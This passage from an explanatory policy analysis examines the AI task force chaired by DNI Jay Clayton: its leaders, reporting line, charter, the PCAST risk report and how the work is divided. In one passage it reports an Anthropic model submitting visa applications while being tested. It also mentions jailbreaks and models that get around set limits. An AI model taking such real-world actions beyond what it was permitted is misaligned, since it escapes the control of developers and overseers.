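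Clayton is the task force's only chair. In mid-October, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described him as the chair and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as a vice chair. In December, Stan listed three vice chairs: Michael, Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. These accounts are later than Ruberry's and more exact about titles, but Ruberry was not far wrong, since Trump named all four as leaders. A December Semafor report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still refers to the task force's "chairs", presumably meaning the same four people.

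Of the four, Ferguson has the most direct legal power over AI companies, because his agency can investigate and sue them. Michael's department can award or withhold contracts. Kupor can help agencies hire people who understand AI, but he has no authority over the companies, and Clayton has no general power to regulate them either. If the task force makes a company do something, it will probably do so through a vice chair's agency or a department outside the leadership.

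The wider membership is less certain. Fortune names only the four leaders. Ruberry adds Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the defense secretary and David Sacks. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also includes Vance and Bessent. The lists are compatible if the four leaders run the group and the others are ordinary members. Vance and Bessent already have large jobs, and a seat may give them little more than a right to be consulted.

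Most of Clayton's rivals for the czar's job now work with him. Of the five people Curi listed in September, Kupor and Michael became his vice chairs, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross runs a working group with him. Bessent, whom Trump ruled out as czar, is reportedly a member. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, who was also named as a candidate in September, attended the December 3 meeting with AI companies. Only Sriram Krishnan and Chamath Palihapitiya have no reported role.

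So Trump may have wanted a chair that competing officials would accept. Clayton had not joined the public jockeying in September, and his rank would have made it easier for Kupor and Michael to serve under him. That fits Curi's report that he was expected to bring cohesion to a divided group. This is decent evidence for the problem-solver explanation, but a compromise candidate would also have been convenient, especially for a president who had promised to decide within days.

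### The mix of security and civilian officials

The membership also allows a rough test of the security explanation. If it is right, security officials should dominate the group.

Two of the task force's four leaders, Clayton and Michael, have security portfolios, while Ferguson and Kupor have civilian ones. Michael's presence is only weak evidence that security was the main concern, because the armed forces buy and use a great deal of AI, and almost any president's AI group would include someone from the Pentagon. Ferguson's presence is harder to explain if security was the main concern. Kupor's is less clear evidence against that explanation, because the June executive order directed his office to help hire cybersecurity specialists.

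The ordinary members do not change the balance much. The defense secretary is a security official, while Vance has no single portfolio. Bessent's job is mainly economic, though he has worked on software flaws and on AI talks with China. Sacks is a technology investor.

The officials who aren't named as members may matter more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June, and the director of the NSA decides which models need special handling. Neither Fortune nor Ruberry mentions either man as a member. Clayton can speak for the NSA to some extent because he coordinates it, but he has no such link to Commerce. Leaving Lutnick off a security task force would be odd, because the export controls are the administration's most forceful security measure.

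This counts only slightly against the security explanation, because the published lists may be incomplete and Clayton can invite Lutnick to a meeting without making him a member. An even split is roughly what one would expect whether Trump chose Clayton for his skill as a manager or because he was available, so it does not help much in choosing between those two explanations.

### The reporting line and the duty to consult

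The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Presidents usually coordinate security policy through the National Security Council, which brings together the officials responsible for defense, diplomacy and intelligence. Trump instead gave oversight to Wiles, who manages the whole White House, including its politics. This arrangement suits both an issue on which he was at odds with voters a month before an election and a president who wants to deal directly with an official he trusts.

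The arrangement adds little to Clayton's access to the president, whom he already advises as DNI. It expands access more for his vice chairs, such as Michael, who normally answers to the defense secretary.

Ferguson's position is more delicate because Congress set up the FTC to work at some distance from the president, and its chairman now helps lead a group that answers to the president's chief of staff. A company that receives a demand from the FTC may wonder whether it has broken the law or annoyed the White House. It might then cooperate faster, but this is quite different from the system of published rules that Clayton administered at the SEC.

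Trump told the task force to consult mostly civilian groups, from consumers to religious organisations. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, are the main link to security because they are obvious targets for hackers.

So far AI companies, which are also on the list, have had the most visible access. According to the October announcement, which Gold quotes, the task force "will engage with frontier model developers" throughout its work, and its leaders met the six signatories of the accord in December. No comparable meeting with consumer or religious groups is publicly known. Such meetings may have happened privately, and the task force still has about two months to hold them. But if the final report reflects nothing these groups wanted, sceptics could fairly conclude that Trump put them on the list for show.

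### The charter and the three risks

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15. According to Gold, this started the 120-day period that Clayton had announced earlier in the month. The report is therefore due about February 12, 2027. If the count had begun with Trump's announcement, it would be due at the start of February.

The White House does not seem to have published the task force's charter, whose wording could help show whether Trump chose Clayton for his office or for himself. The job would pass to Clayton's successor if the charter makes "the director of national intelligence" the chair, but not if it names Clayton. The charter might also show whether the task force has its own staff and budget, and whether its report will be public.

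At the same meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST, the president's council of science and technology advisers. The report will cover three areas:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.** This would include a model that helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers or part of the power grid.
- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps researchers design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.
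- **Model control and accountability.** This presumably means whether developers can keep their models within set limits, and who is responsible when a model gets around them.

Two of the task force's three subjects are conventional security subjects, and the third has a security side, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Job losses, harm to children and the cost of data centers are not on the list, although voters care about all of them. The list is the best evidence so far that security leads the agenda. It also removes some of the doubt about biological threats, which the classified benchmark in the June order did not measure.

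But Clayton may have had little to do with choosing the task force's three areas. They closely follow the accord that the companies signed before Trump named him, which called for controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on models that behave in unintended ways. Anyone who took over the task force in October, even a former venture capitalist with no interest in intelligence, would probably have inherited similar areas.

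The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. A group with 120 days to study a subject has good reason not to discuss solutions at its first meeting, though sceptics could take the omission as a sign that its work will not bind anyone. Clayton had already told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, the Deccan Chronicle reported, but he had not ruled out a role for Congress.

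### Sacks's place at PCAST

PCAST's findings may depend partly on who leads it. Trump made Sacks its co-chair, alongside Kratsios, in March, according to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors. Sacks appears to still be co-chair, since there have been no reports that he resigned or was replaced.

Trump's January 2025 order on the council, in the Federal Register (2025), makes the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto" a co-chair. That was Sacks's formal post until he left the White House in March. If Trump had given Clayton the same title in October, Clayton would have had a claim to Sacks's seat, which the nickname "czar" does not give him. Nobody has reported that Trump did so.

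Sacks reportedly belongs to the task force that asked for the report, and he co-chairs the council that will write it. He has argued for light regulation and helped persuade Trump to hold off on a longer government review of new models, so the council's report on accountability may well recommend that companies manage most of the risk themselves.

The rest of the council also has a stake in the answer. Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Fox Business, and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Three of the accord's six signatories therefore have a chief executive or founder on the council that will advise the government about them. AIP counted one university scientist among the first members, the physicist John Martinis, and called the membership a striking departure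 from earlier councils.

Technology executives know a lot about cybersecurity, and some of their companies spend heavily on it. They are less suited to advising on pathogens, and they have an obvious conflict of interest on accountability. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, so the council may have gained other expertise since. As things stand, the choice of PCAST is some of the better evidence for the sceptics. Clayton could have gone to the national laboratories or the intelligence agencies he coordinates, which have no products to sell, though he may also have asked them.

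### Who does what

The task force took its first action before it had a charter. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications while it was being tested, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Stan reports that the four leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

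A securities lawyer would recognise this language. Since 2001 the SEC has told companies that it will treat them more leniently if they police themselves, report their own misconduct, fix the problem and cooperate. Federal prosecutors make similar offers. The warning calls for much the same behaviour from AI companies.

The SEC can punish a company that stays silent, but the administration had not specified an enforcement process or penalties for its demand, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). The paper describes the demand as mandatory, which seems too strong, at least until the FTC or another agency acts on it.

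The leaders then divided the work. According to Stan, Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross will run the working group on the accord.

Clayton took on the accord rather than the early-warning system. The accord covers internal controls, auditors and board committees, which he knew from corporate law and the SEC, while early warning is the job of intelligence agencies. If Trump had chosen him for his office, the warning system would have been the obvious part of the work to give him. This is probably the strongest evidence in the task force's design that Clayton himself mattered more to Trump's choice than his office did.

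Another plausible reason for the split is that an intelligence chief who collected reports from American companies would alarm civil liberties groups, and perhaps the companies' customers. Michael may have looked like a safer choice, but he fought publicly with Dario Amodei, and Anthropic will now have to report its worst mistakes to a system Michael designed. It is also unclear whether Trump, Wiles or the four leaders themselves decided who would do what.

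Only part of Clayton's AI work has been public. On October 16 he told CNBC's "Squawk Box" that the first meeting had been "very good" and had built on the accord. His task force then seems to have produced few public results until December 3, when it agreed with the companies on dates for their auditors and safety controls. Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement", but still called the accord nonbinding.

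The Commerce Department has an AI safety center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8 that a White House office had recently begun to receive informal reports from the center's officials, which raised concerns about the officials' independence. The reports could help Clayton, who has no technical background in AI, if they reach his task force, but they would help him little if they went only to Kratsios's science office or another part of the White House.

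### Predictions and observations

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What has happened so far | How far this separates it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump chose a trusted problem-solver | Clayton has direct access to Trump and manages competing officials | He chairs alone and reports to Trump and Wiles; several former rivals for the job work with him | Somewhat, though a convenient compromise candidate could have the same role |
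| Trump chose an intelligence chief because AI is a security matter | Security officials dominate, and intelligence agencies do much of the work | Security officials are half of the leadership; two of PCAST's three topics are security subjects; Michael builds the warning system | Very little, because the topics follow the accord and the division of work points the other way |
| Trump chose a former regulator to apply existing law | Clayton concentrates on controls, audits and reporting, and someone enforces the promises | He runs the accord working group; the companies have dates; no penalties for breaking the accord | Clearly from the security explanation, but hardly at all from convenience until someone enforces a promise |
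| Clayton was convenient and would not slow AI | Few costs for companies, and conclusions only after the elections | The commitments are voluntary; the report is due in February; technology executives advise on risk | Weakly, because a regulator who relies on existing law would also start without new rules |

The explanations in the last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because under either one, a task force would begin with voluntary promises and no new legislation. The difference should appear only when a company breaks a promise, and the first deadlines have not yet passed.

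### What would settle each point

The companies' last deadline is January 31, twelve days before the task force's report is due, so Clayton will know which of them hired an auditor and set minimum standards, and he can say so in the report. If he names a company that missed a deadline, or if the FTC investigates one for claiming safeguards it does not have, that would considerably strengthen the regulator explanation. If the task force quietly extends a missed deadline, that would support the sceptics.

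If the report calls on Congress to make audits compulsory and Trump supports the proposal, that would be strong evidence against the idea that he wanted someone who would leave the industry alone. A report that recommends no new law would be ambiguous, because Trump had promised from the start to rely on the existing justice system.

It should be easier to tell whether security leads the agenda. The PCAST report and the final report will both have to give some subjects more space than others, and the final report may assign tasks to particular agencies. Security will have led in practice if most of those tasks go to the NSA, the Pentagon and Cairncross's office, but not if the FTC and the Commerce Department's testers get a large share. Neither result would prove what Trump was thinking in October, but a civilian plan would make the security explanation hard to defend.

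The 120-day report can provide almost no evidence of whether Trump chose Clayton for his personal qualities or because he was director of national intelligence. A better test would be who runs the task force if Clayton leaves ODNI. If he kept it, the office could not have mattered much to Trump's choice. If the next director inherited it, the office probably did matter. Testimony might provide an earlier answer. White House aides such as Wiles often refuse to appear before Congress, but intelligence chiefs testify regularly, and a senator could ask Clayton when Trump first raised the job with him and what reason Trump gave.
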